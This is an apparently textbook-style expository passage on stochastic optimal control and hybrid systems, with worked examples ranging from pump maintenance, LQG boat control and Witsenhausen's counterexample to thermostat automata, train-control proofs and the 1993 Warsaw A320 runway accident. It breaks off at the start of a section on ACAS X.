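J(k, b) = min over u of { E[c(x, u) | b] + Σ P(y | b, u) · J(k+1, b′) }

The sum runs over the possible next measurements y, and b′ is the belief after action u and measurement y. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) is an early treatment of this kind of problem.

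The controller can discard the rest of its history because the recursion doesn't use it. The expected cost of today's action and the probabilities of tomorrow's measurements depend only on how likely each state is, and the new belief follows from the old one, the action and the new measurement. So if two histories lead to the same b, the same policy is best for both from then on. This assumes that the model is right. If the alarm actually sounds on 40% of healthy mornings, b is no longer the true probability and the controller will replace too many pumps.

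In AI, a stochastic control problem with an uncertain state is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, defines it as a Markov decision process in which the state may be uncertain and the controller may acquire information about it. The survey formulates quality control, machine maintenance and internal auditing problems as POMDPs.

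Suppose the alarm is broken and two days remain. Running the pump on both days has an expected cost of 2 + 18b, and replacing it today costs 17, so the controller should replace it if b is above 0.83. The cost-to-go is the lower of these two costs, so its graph against b is made of two straight lines. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* proves that the cost-to-go is always piecewise linear when finitely many decisions remain, and illustrates the result with another machine-maintenance problem.

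### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian case

The belief recursion is usually too large to solve exactly. The main exception is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, which has a linear plant, a quadratic cost and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The simplest version is

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = x(k) + v(k)

Here x could be a boat's distance in metres from the spot where it should stay. The boat drifts by w each minute, its position sensor is wrong by v, and w and v both have mean 0 and variance 1. The optimal controller minimizes the average of x² + u² per step.

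Take a perfect sensor first, and suppose the cost-to-go from the next step is S times the square of the next state, plus a constant. The controller then minimises x² + u² + S(x + u)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = −S/(1 + S) · x

and the cost-to-go from the present step is again a multiple of x², with S replaced by 1 + S/(1 + S). Starting from S = 1 at the last step, the multiples are 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on towards 1.618, the positive solution of S² = S + 1. The feedback gain S/(1 + S) settles at 0.618. Each disturbance adds S times its variance, so the average cost is 1.618 per step.

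With the noisy sensor, the belief state stays Gaussian and two numbers describe it, a mean and a variance. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, keeps both up to date. If M is the variance just before a measurement, the new estimate is

estimate = prediction + M/(M + 1) · (y − prediction)

and the variance falls to M/(M + 1). A minute of drift then adds 1. So M follows the same recursion as S, and it too settles at 1.618, which makes the Kalman gain 0.618. For example, if the filter predicts that the boat is at 2 metres and the sensor reads 4, the new estimate is 3.24 metres. The controller then moves the boat back by 0.618 × 3.24 = 2 metres, and the next prediction is 1.24.

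| Sensor and controller | Average x² | Average u² | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor, gain 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.45 | 1.62 |
| Noisy sensor, Kalman filter, gain 0.618 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| Noisy sensor, raw reading, gain 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.00 | 2.62 |
| Noisy sensor, raw reading, gain 0.41 | 1.79 | 0.47 | 2.26 |

The noisy sensor adds 0.618 to the cost, which equals the variance that remains after each measurement. The last row shows that a well-tuned controller without memory does almost as well as the optimal one. The Kalman filter is more valuable when the sensors don't measure part of the state, because it can, for example, estimate speed from a series of noisy position measurements.

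### Separation and certainty equivalence

The feedback gain does not depend on the sensor noise, and the Kalman gain does not depend on the cost. If the variance of the sensor noise rises from 1 to 100, the Kalman gain drops to 0.095 and the average cost rises to 11.1, but the best feedback gain is still 0.618. If the weight on u² rises from 1 to 4 instead, the feedback gain drops to 0.39 and the Kalman gain stays the same. Under the separation principle, engineers can design the estimator and the feedback rule separately, and the combination is still optimal.

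Certainty equivalence is a stronger property. It means that the optimal feedback rule is the same as for the plant without noise, but uses the state estimate in place of the true state.

Both properties hold here because no action affects the accuracy of the estimates. The filter includes the known input u in its prediction, and the recursion for M contains neither inputs nor readings. The controller therefore acts only to move the boat. In their lecture slides, Bernhardsson and Åström attribute the popularity of LQG design partly to its simple formulas and its ability to handle many inputs and outputs. They add that the optimal cost gives an absolute scale of merit, since it is the best that any controller could achieve on the same model.

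### Dual control

In most problems, some actions do affect what the controller will learn. With two days left and b = 0.5, running the pump with the broken alarm has an expected cost of 11. If an inspector first reveals the pump's condition, the expected cost falls to the average of 2 and 17, or 9.5. An inspection is therefore worth up to 1.5 in this case, but nothing when b is 0.

An ordinary control input both steers the plant and tests it. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied this around 1960 and named it dual control. Suppose a room is 3 degrees too warm. One notch on a dial changes the temperature by one degree, but there is an even chance that the electrician wired the dial backwards. The penalty each hour is the squared temperature error.

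If the controller leaves the dial alone, the cost is 9 an hour, or 90 over ten hours. If it turns the dial by one notch, the error becomes either 2 or 4 degrees, and the average cost for that hour is 10. The controller then knows which way the dial is wired and can remove the whole error with the next turn, so the average total cost is also 10. A certainty-equivalent controller would replace the dial's unknown effect with its average, which is zero. It would therefore leave the dial alone and never learn how it is wired.

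Kappen writes that the best way to explore an unknown environment is in general not part of the control problem. It becomes part of the problem if the designer can assign a probability to each possible environment. The environment is then a hidden part of the state, and the belief recursion determines how much exploration is worthwhile, but the size of the resulting problem makes it hard to solve. Without such probabilities, Kappen's remark applies, and methods such as reinforcement learning need another rule for exploring.

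### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Separation can also fail when two controllers work on the same task with different information, even if the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. Hans Witsenhausen published the standard example in 1968.

The initial state x₀ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 25. Controller 1 observes x₀ exactly and adds u₁ to produce x₁. Controller 2 observes x₁ only through a sensor with noise of variance 1, and can subtract any amount from x₁. The total cost is 0.04u₁² plus the square of whatever remains. If controller 2 also received x₀, it could calculate x₁ and remove it completely, and the minimum total cost would be zero.

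Without x₀, the best linear policies have a cost of 0.96, barely below the 25/26, or 0.9615, from leaving controller 1 idle. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) gives a much better policy that can be checked by hand. Controller 1 moves a positive state to +4 and a negative one to −4. Controller 2 subtracts 4 if its reading is positive and −4 if it is negative. The moves cost 0.04 × (41 − 40 × 0.798), or about 0.363. Controller 2 picks the wrong sign only if the noise exceeds 4 standard deviations. These errors add less than 0.011, so the total is below 0.3742.

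This policy works because controller 1 uses the state as a message, moving it to values that controller 2 can tell apart despite the noise. A linear rule can't do this, since it only stretches or shrinks the bell curve.

Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, explain that dynamic programming does not apply because controller 2 never receives controller 1's observation, so there is no single growing history from which to form a belief state. They derive two coupled equations for pairs of policies in which neither controller can improve the result by changing its policy alone. Such a pair need not be optimal. The best linear pair meets this condition, but its cost is more than twice that of the two-point policy.

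The optimal policies for Witsenhausen's numbers are still unknown. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) helps explain why they are hard to find by proving exactly when linear policies are optimal. Let σ be the standard deviation of x₀, with sensor noise of variance 1, and let k² be the weight on u₁². If σ is at most 0.5, linear policies are optimal for every k. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. Witsenhausen used σ = 5 and k = 0.2. The threshold for that σ is about 1.98, so linear policies are not optimal in his case.

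Below the threshold, Lu and Li proved that the optimal rule for controller 1 is not "tame". The ratio of x₁ to x₀ never approaches a limit as x₀ grows, so no finite formula built from polynomials, roots, exponentials and logarithms can describe the rule exactly. They suggest that numerical approximation may remain most practical. Their result doesn't rule out a simple policy with nearly the optimal cost. Their own numerical search, which they ran to test the theorem, reached a cost of 0.1736, compared with 0.404 for Witsenhausen's original two-level policy.

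Zhu and Başar extend the problem to longer chains, where each middle controller must read a message and pass it on through the same action. With three controllers and similar numbers, they found three local minima among linear policies. The lowest, with a cost of about 0.90, divided the work between the first two controllers. This policy was the best of the three only when the initial variance was between roughly 21.9 and 28.2. At each end of that range the best gains jumped, so a small change in the plant could require a completely different division of labour.

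Whether linear controllers are optimal also depends on the choice of expected cost as the objective. *Linear Controllers are Uniformly Optimal for the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (Rotkowitz, 2006) shows that they are optimal when expected cost is replaced with the induced norm, the largest factor by which the system can amplify its random inputs.

### Tables and model predictive control

Even with a single controller and a known state, the recursion quickly becomes too large as state variables are added. If a designer divides each variable into ten values, a plant with two variables needs a table of 100 entries, and an aircraft with twelve (its position, orientation and their rates of change) needs a trillion. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. Tables remain practical for a handful of variables, and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X uses such a table.

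Belief states make the problem worse, because a belief over 20 possible states has 19 free numbers. Using the flat pieces of the cost-to-go avoids a grid, but the number of pieces also grows quickly. With two actions and two possible readings, as for the pump with its alarm, there can be 2 pieces one day from the end, 8 two days from the end, then 128 and 32,768 on the two days before that. Many are redundant, but not enough to make large problems easy.

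Kappen describes a class of nonlinear problems that avoids some of this growth. The control input must enter the dynamics linearly and its cost must be quadratic, but the rest of the dynamics and cost can take any form. A logarithmic transformation then turns the recursion into an average over random trajectories, which a computer can estimate by sampling. The resulting policies can differ noticeably from certainty-equivalent ones. When a vehicle approaches an obstacle that it could pass on either side, the optimal policy is to go straight at first and steer to one side only at a certain distance. Until then, random disturbances may push the vehicle to one side without any control effort.

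Model predictive control plans only a few steps ahead from the current state and re-plans after each measurement, so it doesn't need a complete policy. For the boat with a perfect sensor, a plan that includes the cost of one future state gives a feedback gain of 0.5 and an average cost of 1.667. Including two future states gives a gain of 0.6 and an average cost of 1.619. The optimum is 1.618, so planning further ahead hardly helps in this example.

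The planner can also enforce hard limits, which the LQG formulas cannot express. A cruise control could consider only plans that keep the car below the legal maximum. But a short horizon can lead the plant into a state from which every plan breaks the limit. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that plans one second ahead does not account for a wall until the wall is 20 metres away. If the car can brake at no more than 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 14 m/s or more. Designers usually prevent this by requiring each plan to end in a state from which the controller can continue safely.

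A standard model predictive controller also plans as if no further measurements will arrive. It corrects its plan when they do, but because it assigns no value to gaining information, it would never turn the dial in the overheated room just to test the wiring.

### Optimal controllers with small stability margins

LQG control assumes a correct model, and its optimality doesn't protect it against small errors in that model. When the controller measures the whole state, the continuous-time version with a quadratic cost has stability margins that Bernhardsson and Åström give as 60° of phase and any gain from half the nominal value upwards. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there are no guaranteed margins when a Kalman filter estimates the state.

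Doyle proved this with an unstable plant that has two state variables, one input and one measurement. Let m be the ratio of the actuator's real strength to its strength in the model. The closed loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m) · f · d > 0

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) comes from the feedback gain and d = 2 + √(4 + s) from the Kalman gain. The designer chooses q, the weight on the state in the cost, and s, the assumed strength of the disturbance. With both equal to 1, the product f · d is 17.9, and an actuator 5.6% stronger than the model makes the loop unstable. With both equal to 100, an error of 0.7% is enough. The tolerance can become as small as one likes, although each controller is optimal for its model.

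Not every optimal controller is this fragile. The boat's controller, with its two gains of 0.618, remains stable until the engine is six times as strong as the model assumes. Doyle's result means designers have to check the stability margins in each case, because the optimisation does not guarantee them.

Robust control, which developed largely in response, makes the model error part of the design problem. The designer specifies a set of possible plants instead of one. Suppose the real plant's frequency response may differ from the model's by a fraction of up to Δ(ω) at frequency ω. If the loop is stable for the model and the error adds no unstable poles, it is stable for every plant in the set provided that

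|L(iω)/(1 + L(iω))| · Δ(ω) < 1 at every frequency

where L is the loop's frequency response, as in classical control. An H-infinity design minimises the peak of such quantities, so it optimises for the worst case instead of the average. This is a good answer to Doyle's objection, but it depends on an honest estimate of Δ. An estimate that is too small leaves the old problem in place, and one that is too large makes the controller sluggish because it must guard against plants that will never occur. Bode's integral still limits what any such design can achieve.

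### Expected cost and rare disasters

The other criticism concerns the objective. Suppose one option costs 1 for certain, and another costs 500 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing. A controller that minimises expected cost will choose the risky option, because its expected cost is 0.5.

The risky option can be the right choice when the controller faces the same decision many times and can absorb the losses. Over a thousand independent decisions, it costs 500 on average, while the safe option costs 1000. The risky total exceeds 1000 only if at least three disasters occur, which has a probability of about 8%. If the first disaster destroys the plant, however, there are no later decisions to average over. In that case, 500 is too low a cost to assign to a disaster, and any cost above 1000 would reverse the choice, but whoever sets the cost function then has to put a reliable number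 on an event that may never have happened.

Risk-sensitive control instead changes how the controller combines costs and probabilities. It minimises

(1/θ) · ln E[exp(θ · cost)]

where a larger θ gives more weight to bad outcomes. For small θ, this is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. The certain cost of 1 still counts as 1. At θ = 0.01 the risky option counts as 13.8, and the preference between the two already reverses at a θ of about 0.0025.

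For the boat with a perfect sensor, setting θ = 0.1 raises the best feedback gain from 0.618 to 0.72. Certainty equivalence no longer holds, because the best gain depends on the size of the disturbances. As θ approaches 0.25, the gain approaches 1, and above 0.25 the exponential average is infinite whatever the controller does.

The limiting gain of 1 also solves a worst-case problem. With u = −x, each new state equals the latest disturbance, so over a long run the total cost is twice the sum of the squared disturbances, whatever they are. No controller can guarantee a smaller factor. If a steady current pushes the boat by 1 metre a minute, the cost per step is 2 with this gain and 3.62 with the gain of 0.618. With purely random drift, the average cost is still 2 with the gain of 1 but falls to 1.62 with the gain of 0.618. The higher gain therefore protects against persistent disturbances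 but performs worse on average when the drift is random.

Chance-constrained control keeps expected cost as the objective but limits the probability of failure. A limit of 0.0001 excludes the risky option, while a limit of 0.01 allows it. Many engineers find such a limit easier to justify than a value of θ. But the constraint doesn't depend on how bad a failure is, so a 0.001 probability of losing 5 million satisfies the same limit as a 0.001 probability of losing 500. The limit also has to cover the right period. A controller with an independent failure probability of 0.001 at every step has a 63% chance of at least one failure in a thousand steps.

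## Hybrid control of plants that switch between modes

Hybrid control handles plants that vary smoothly but also switch between modes, such as a house with a thermostat or a car with gears. Antsaklis and Nerode (1998) write in *Hybrid Control Systems* that hybrid models are also practical when the plant itself is smooth, because a designer can often replace one difficult set of equations with several easy ones and a rule for switching between them.

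### The hybrid automaton

The standard model is the hybrid automaton. Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry build it from eight parts in *Modeling of Hybrid Systems*. The table shows these parts for a thermostat, with time in minutes, an outside temperature of 10 degrees, and a heater that adds 2 degrees a minute.

| Part | Meaning | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Modes | The separate operating conditions | Off, on |
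| Continuous state | The variables that change smoothly | Room temperature T |
| Differential equations | How the state changes in each mode | Off: T' = −0.1(T − 10); on: T' = −0.1(T − 10) + 2 |
| Initial states | Where a run may start | Off, at 21 degrees |
| Invariants | The states in which a mode may continue | Off: T ≥ 19; on: T ≤ 21 |
| Edges | The switches that exist | Off to on, on to off |
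| Guards | The states in which a switch may happen | Off to on: T ≤ 19; on to off: T ≥ 21 |
| Resets | What a switch does to the continuous state | Nothing, T keeps its value |

With the heater off, the room cools from 21 to 19 degrees. Its excess over 10 degrees falls from 11 to 9, which takes 10·ln(11/9), or about 2.0 minutes. With the heater on, the equation can be written as T' = −0.1(T − 30), so the gap to 30 degrees falls from 11 to 9, which also takes about 2.0 minutes. The temperature keeps cycling between 19 and 21 degrees about every four minutes, which is acceptable for a house.

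A guard permits a switch, and an invariant forces one by forbidding the current mode to continue. In this thermostat both take effect at the same temperature, so there is only one possible run. Johansson and colleagues describe a less exact thermostat that turns the radiator on somewhere between 16 and 18 degrees. At 17 degrees the radiator may come on or stay off, and at 16 it must come on. One automaton therefore describes many thermostats, and a proof about it must cover every possible run. The modeller can also make mistakes that have no physical counterpart. If the off mode had to end at 19 degrees but the guard allowed the switch only at 18, the run would stop at 19 with no legal way to continue.

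Resets describe sudden changes such as collisions, but a controller can use them too. In 1958, J. C. Clegg proposed resetting a controller's integral term to zero whenever the error crosses zero. Johansson and colleagues give the lag of this integrator as 38 degrees, compared with 90 for an ordinary one, so it can improve the phase margin, but it can also cause oscillations.

### Endless switching

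Suppose the thermostat has one threshold, at 20 degrees, instead of two. At that temperature, the room warms by 1 degree a minute with the heater on and cools by 1 degree a minute with it off. When the temperature reaches 20, each mode immediately triggers a switch to the other, so the automaton switches infinitely often in zero time. In a real house, a one-second delay in the relay would make the heater switch every two seconds, or 43,200 times a day. The gap between thresholds at 19 and 21 degrees, which engineers call hysteresis, reduces this to about 720 switches a day.

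In other models the switches are separate in time but crowd together. Drop a ball from 5 metres, take gravity as 10 m/s², and let each bounce reverse the ball's velocity and halve it. The ball lands after 1 second at 10 m/s, spends 1 second in the air after the first bounce, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The total is

1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 3 seconds

so the model makes infinitely many bounces in 3 seconds and doesn't define what happens afterwards. Control theorists call this Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a motion into infinitely many parts. A real ball stops bouncing because the simple collision rule fails for tiny bounces.

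Zeno behaviour can also make a false safety claim look proven. Johansson and colleagues describe two leaking water tanks that share one inflow pipe, with a controller that points the pipe at whichever tank has fallen to its minimum level. Suppose each tank loses 2 litres a minute and the pipe supplies 3. Tank 1 starts at its minimum with the pipe pointing at it, and tank 2 starts one litre above its minimum. Tank 2 reaches its minimum after half a minute, when tank 1 has gained half a litre. The pipe then switches to tank 2, and the next phase lasts a quarter of a minute, the one after that an eighth, and so on. In every state the automaton reaches, both tanks are at or above their minimum. But together the tanks lose 1 litre a minute more than they receive, and they started with only 1 litre above their minimums, so the model's clock never gets past one minute. If the pipe takes even a second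 to move, time does continue past that point, and a tank falls below its minimum. An engineer who verifies such a model must therefore also check that its clock can keep advancing without limit.

### Stable modes that are unstable together

Each mode of a plant may be stable while the switched system is not. Branicky (1995), in *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, gives an example with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, which follow x' = Ax in one mode and x' = Bx in the other. With a semicolon between the rows, the matrices are

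A = [−0.1 1; −10 −0.1]

B = [−0.1 10; −1 −0.1]

In either mode alone, the state spirals in towards zero. Each turn takes about 2 seconds and shrinks the state by 18%. But if the plant uses A whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs and B whenever they have the same sign, a state that starts at (1, 0) moves to (0, −3.0), (−9.1, 0), (0, 27) and then (82, 0), growing 82-fold in one turn.

Apart from the slow decay, A moves the state around a tall ellipse and B moves it around a wide one. Under this switching rule, the state follows each ellipse only through the quarters where it moves outwards, so it grows. If we exchange the two modes, the state follows the inward quarters instead and shrinks to less than 1% of its size in each turn. Changing the four entries of −0.1 to +0.1 makes each mode unstable by itself, but under the exchanged rule the state still shrinks to about 1.2% of its size per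 turn. We therefore can't tell whether the switched system is stable just from whether each mode is stable.

### Lyapunov functions and dwell time

To prove stability without solving the equations, control theorists look for a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity, like energy, that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. For the two modes above we can use

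V_A = 10x₁² + x₂²

V_B = x₁² + 10x₂²

Each function decreases at a continuously compounded rate of 20% per second while its own mode is active. If one function decreased in both modes, the system would be stable however it switched. No such function exists here, because one switching rule makes the state grow. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, add the converse for linear modes, that a common Lyapunov function exists whenever the system is stable under all switching. This function need not be quadratic, though, and computers can easily search only for quadratic ones.

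Branicky's theorem on multiple Lyapunov functions has weaker conditions. Each mode may have its own function, which must decrease while that mode is active and, each time the mode is switched on, must be no higher than it was the previous time. Under the unstable rule, V_A is 10 when A first becomes active at (1, 0) and 820 when A next becomes active at (−9.1, 0), so the second condition fails. If the controller instead uses A below the horizontal axis and B above it, each mode lasts half a turn and V_A falls from 10 to 6.7 between successive activations of A. V_B falls by the same proportion, so the system is stable.

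The other remedy is to switch slowly. When the controller switches from A to B, V_B can be at most ten times V_A, and the same is true the other way round. If every mode stays active for at least τ seconds, the decay in that time outweighs the jump provided that

10·e^(−0.2τ) < 1

which means a minimum dwell time of 11.5 seconds. This estimate is surprisingly tight. A controller that switches every 11.42 seconds, which is 23 quarter-turns, can still make the state grow by about 1% per switch.

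Lin and Antsaklis explain that occasional quick switches do no lasting harm if switching is slow enough on average. The number of switches up to time t must not exceed N₀ + t/τ, where N₀ allows for a burst and τ is the average dwell time. In this example, an average dwell time of more than 11.5 seconds is enough, although a burst of three switches could first multiply the Lyapunov value by up to a thousand. A dwell time also has a drawback that the stability theorem doesn't cover. A controller that has just entered the wrong mode must stay in it for 11.5 seconds, which is too long for a car about to hit something.

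A switched system with two state variables can be tested for stability by trying only constant and periodic switching patterns, because the most dangerous patterns are of these kinds. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007), in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, asked whether this test also works with more variables if every weighted average of the modes is stable. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that it doesn't. Shorten and colleagues also point to results showing that the problem of determining whether a system is stable under switching is, in general, NP-hard or even undecidable.

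### Checking every run automatically

The usual safety question is reachability, or whether any run of the automaton can reach a bad state. Simulation can't check every run, because it tries one at a time and there are infinitely many. For some kinds of automaton, an algorithm can cover all the runs and always finish with the right answer.

Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved this in the early 1990s for timed automata. In a timed automaton, every continuous variable is a clock, and all clocks run at the same rate. A switch may reset clocks to zero, and guards compare clocks with whole numbers. A clock has infinitely many readings, but only a few differences between them matter. If there is one clock and the guards use no number above 3, there are eight cases: exactly 0, 1, 2 or 3, one of the three gaps between them, or anything above 3. With several clocks, the algorithm also records which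 will reach a whole number next. This gives a finite map that a computer can search, though its size grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

Unlike a clock, temperature changes at a varying rate, but we can bound that rate. Between 19 and 21 degrees, the room in our example cools at 0.9 to 1.1 degrees a minute with the heater off and warms at 0.9 to 1.1 with it on. An automaton that uses only such fixed bounds is called rectangular. In this version of the thermostat, each heating or cooling phase lasts between 1.82 and 2.22 minutes, so an algorithm can prove that the heater never runs for more than 2.3 minutes at a stretch. It can't prove a limit of 2.1 minutes, although the original thermostat meets that limit, because the bounds also allow rooms that warm more slowly.

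Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya proved in the 1990s that reachability is decidable for initialized rectangular automata. In an initialized automaton, any switch that changes a variable's rate also resets that variable to a value from a fixed range. The thermostat meets this condition because the heater always comes on at exactly 19 degrees, so resetting the temperature to 19 changes nothing. The automaton is no longer initialized if it also has a stopwatch for the heater's total running time, because the stopwatch must pause when the heater goes off and keep its value until the heater comes on again. Henzinger and colleagues showed that adding a single stopwatch of this kind to ordinary clocks makes reachability undecidable in general.

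The proofs of undecidability use the automaton to simulate a computer. A continuous variable can hold the contents of the computer's memory, and switches between modes can carry out the program's steps. An algorithm that always decided reachability could then decide whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. Branicky showed that smooth differential equations in three variables can simulate a universal Turing machine without any switching. Such constructions need unlimited precision or range, which no physical plant has. The theorems rule out a method that works for every automaton, but an engineer may still be able to decide reachability for a particular plant.

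Verification tools for harder automata calculate a set that contains every reachable state and may contain others. If this set avoids the bad states, the plant is safe as modelled. If it doesn't, the danger may be real or may only result from the tool's rounding, as with the limit of 2.1 minutes.

### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

The alternative is to write a proof and have a computer check each step. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic describes a hybrid system as a short program built from assignments, tests, choices, repetition and differential equations. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of the program α. Quantities such as braking power can stay as symbols, so one proof can cover all trains, not just one with particular numbers. However, somebody usually has to supply the main idea of the proof, an invariant, which here means a property that stays true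 throughout. The invariants of an automaton are instead conditions for remaining in a mode.

Platzer and Jan-David Quesel applied the logic to the European Train Control System in 2009. A radio centre tells each train how far it may go. Let m be that limit, z the train's position, v its forward speed and b the deceleration its brakes can provide. The invariant is

v² ≤ 2b(m − z)

The inequality means that the train can still stop in time. It also implies that the train has not passed m, because v² cannot be negative. While the train brakes, both sides change at the rate −2bv, so braking can never make the inequality false. This step does not require solving the differential equation.

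The train may also accelerate, by at most A, for up to ε seconds before the controller checks again. The invariant survives if the controller permits this only when

m − z ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

and brakes otherwise. Each cycle of the controller therefore starts and ends with the invariant true, so it holds after any number of cycles.

For a train at 40 m/s with b = 1, A = 0.5 and ε = 1, the required distance is 800 + 60.4, or about 860 metres. After accelerating for a second, the train is moving at 40.5 m/s with about 820 metres left, which is exactly its stopping distance. Another controller could choose the speed in normal running, with this rule overriding it when necessary, as in the Simplex architecture for backup control. Platzer and Quesel also proved versions with disturbances and with a PI controller for the speed, and the logic was later used in a proof about ACAS X.

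The proof holds only if the train can decelerate at a rate of at least b. If wet rails reduced the deceleration in the example from 1 to 0.8 m/s², this assumption would be false and the train would stop 205 metres too late, even though every step of the proof is correct.

### The automated highway

Verification becomes harder as the number of vehicles grows, so designers often arrange the control in layers. In the 1990s, researchers at Berkeley developed an influential layered design for highways on which computers drive the cars. Pravin Varaiya proposed that the cars travel in platoons. Johansson and colleagues describe a plan in which cars within a platoon keep 1 to 5 metres apart, while platoons keep 30 to 60 metres apart.

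The short gaps keep the relative speed low if two cars collide while braking. Say two cars are travelling at 25 m/s and brake at the same moment, the front car at 8 m/s² and the rear car at 5 m/s². With a gap of 1 metre, they collide at a relative speed of 2.4 m/s. This rises to 5.5 m/s with a gap of 5 metres and about 9 m/s with 15 metres, because the difference in speed has more time to build up. Above 23.4 metres, they don't collide. Medium gaps are therefore more dangerous than short or long ones, and the plan avoids them except during manoeuvres.

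The controller has four layers, two on the roadside and two on board each car. The roadside network layer routes traffic between highways, and the link layer sets the speed and size of the platoons on each stretch. The onboard coordination layer chooses among a few discrete manoeuvres (join, split, change lane, enter and exit) and exchanges messages with neighbouring cars to coordinate each one. The regulation layer below it carries out the manoeuvre with continuous feedback laws for throttle, brakes and steering.

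The difficulty is ensuring that the discrete layer never commands something the continuous layer can't do safely. In *A Design Framework for Hierarchical, Hybrid Control*, Lygeros, Godbole and Sastry (1997) start with the continuous layer. They treat the design of a car's controller as a game against neighbouring cars that behave in the worst possible way. Solving the game gives a feedback law and the set of starting conditions from which that law is guaranteed to work. The discrete layer may start a manoeuvre only from this set, so it doesn't need a detailed model of engines and tyres. The designer also ranks safety above efficiency, so that a gain in efficiency can't justify a loss of safety.

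If the car loses the game, no controller can guarantee safety against neighbours who may do anything. Communication can solve this by restricting what the neighbours do. In the braking example, if the front car agreed not to brake harder than 6 m/s², a gap of 10.4 metres would prevent a collision. This is more realistic than modelling other drivers as a disturbance, like wind, but the guarantee now depends on the agreement, which a driver may have to break to avoid hitting a fallen tree.

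Lygeros and colleagues know of no formal technique for working out how much coordination a problem needs, so designers using their method rely on heuristics and insight from the lower layer. Designers must also use their own judgement to turn a general aim, such as more traffic with the same safety, into cost functions.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 landing in Warsaw in heavy rain ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the logical conditions under which the aircraft's braking devices could work. In a hybrid automaton, these conditions are guards on the switch from flying to braking.

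| Device | Condition | Time after the first wheels touched |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers, panels that destroy the wings' lift | Both main landing-gear legs compressed, or the wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots | 11 s until fully open |
| Thrust reversers | Both main landing-gear legs compressed | 14 s until full power |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main legs turning faster than 80% of a reference speed | About 13 s |

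Such locks are meant to prevent accidents like the one in 1991, when a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 and all 223 people on board died.

Earlier aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that pilots often add speed after such a warning in case the wind drops. The crew added 20 knots and landed with the right wing low to counter a crosswind, but the wind had since shifted behind them. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Because of the extra speed, the wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left leg did not compress until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. A leg needed a load of 6,300 kg to count as compressed. The logic didn't release the spoilers, which would have shifted weight from the wings to the wheels, until the wheels were already carrying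 enough weight.

The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots. If it had braked from first touchdown at the average deceleration in the report, it would have needed about 1,830 metres to stop, and 2,030 metres remained. The estimate is rough because one set of wheels on a wet runway cannot brake as well as two, but it suggests that the aircraft could have stopped on the runway without the delay.

The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The commission also said that the design of the braking logic and the manual's lack of information about stopping distances at higher speeds affected what the crew did. This order of blame seems fair, but the braking logic is more instructive for controller design.

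The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers began to work as soon as their conditions held, so the logic apparently did what its designers had specified. The designers needed to know whether the aircraft was on the ground, and as a proxy they tested whether both legs carried weight or both sets of wheels were spinning. The proxy is accurate on a normal landing, but this aircraft landed fast on a wet runway, with one leg touching first, and it was on the ground for nine seconds before the test was met. A proof that the spoilers open whenever the aircraft is "on the ground" would have succeeded if it had defined "on the ground" by the same test. To find the fault, a verifier would have needed a model of the landing that included lift, water on the runway and touchdown on one leg.

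The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency override for the crew. An override would probably have helped at Warsaw, where the pilots believed that both sets of wheels were down and tried to brake at once. But it would also let a crew with the same mistaken belief open the spoilers or reversers in the air.

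## An aircraft collision-avoidance system worked through

Work on the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) combined stochastic control with hybrid-system proof. Engineers used dynamic programming to compute the system's policy, and a separate group used differential dynamic logic to look for mistakes in it. ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that large airliners worldwide must carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft by radio and tell pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. The pilots still fly the aircraft, so they are part of the plant, the process being controlled.

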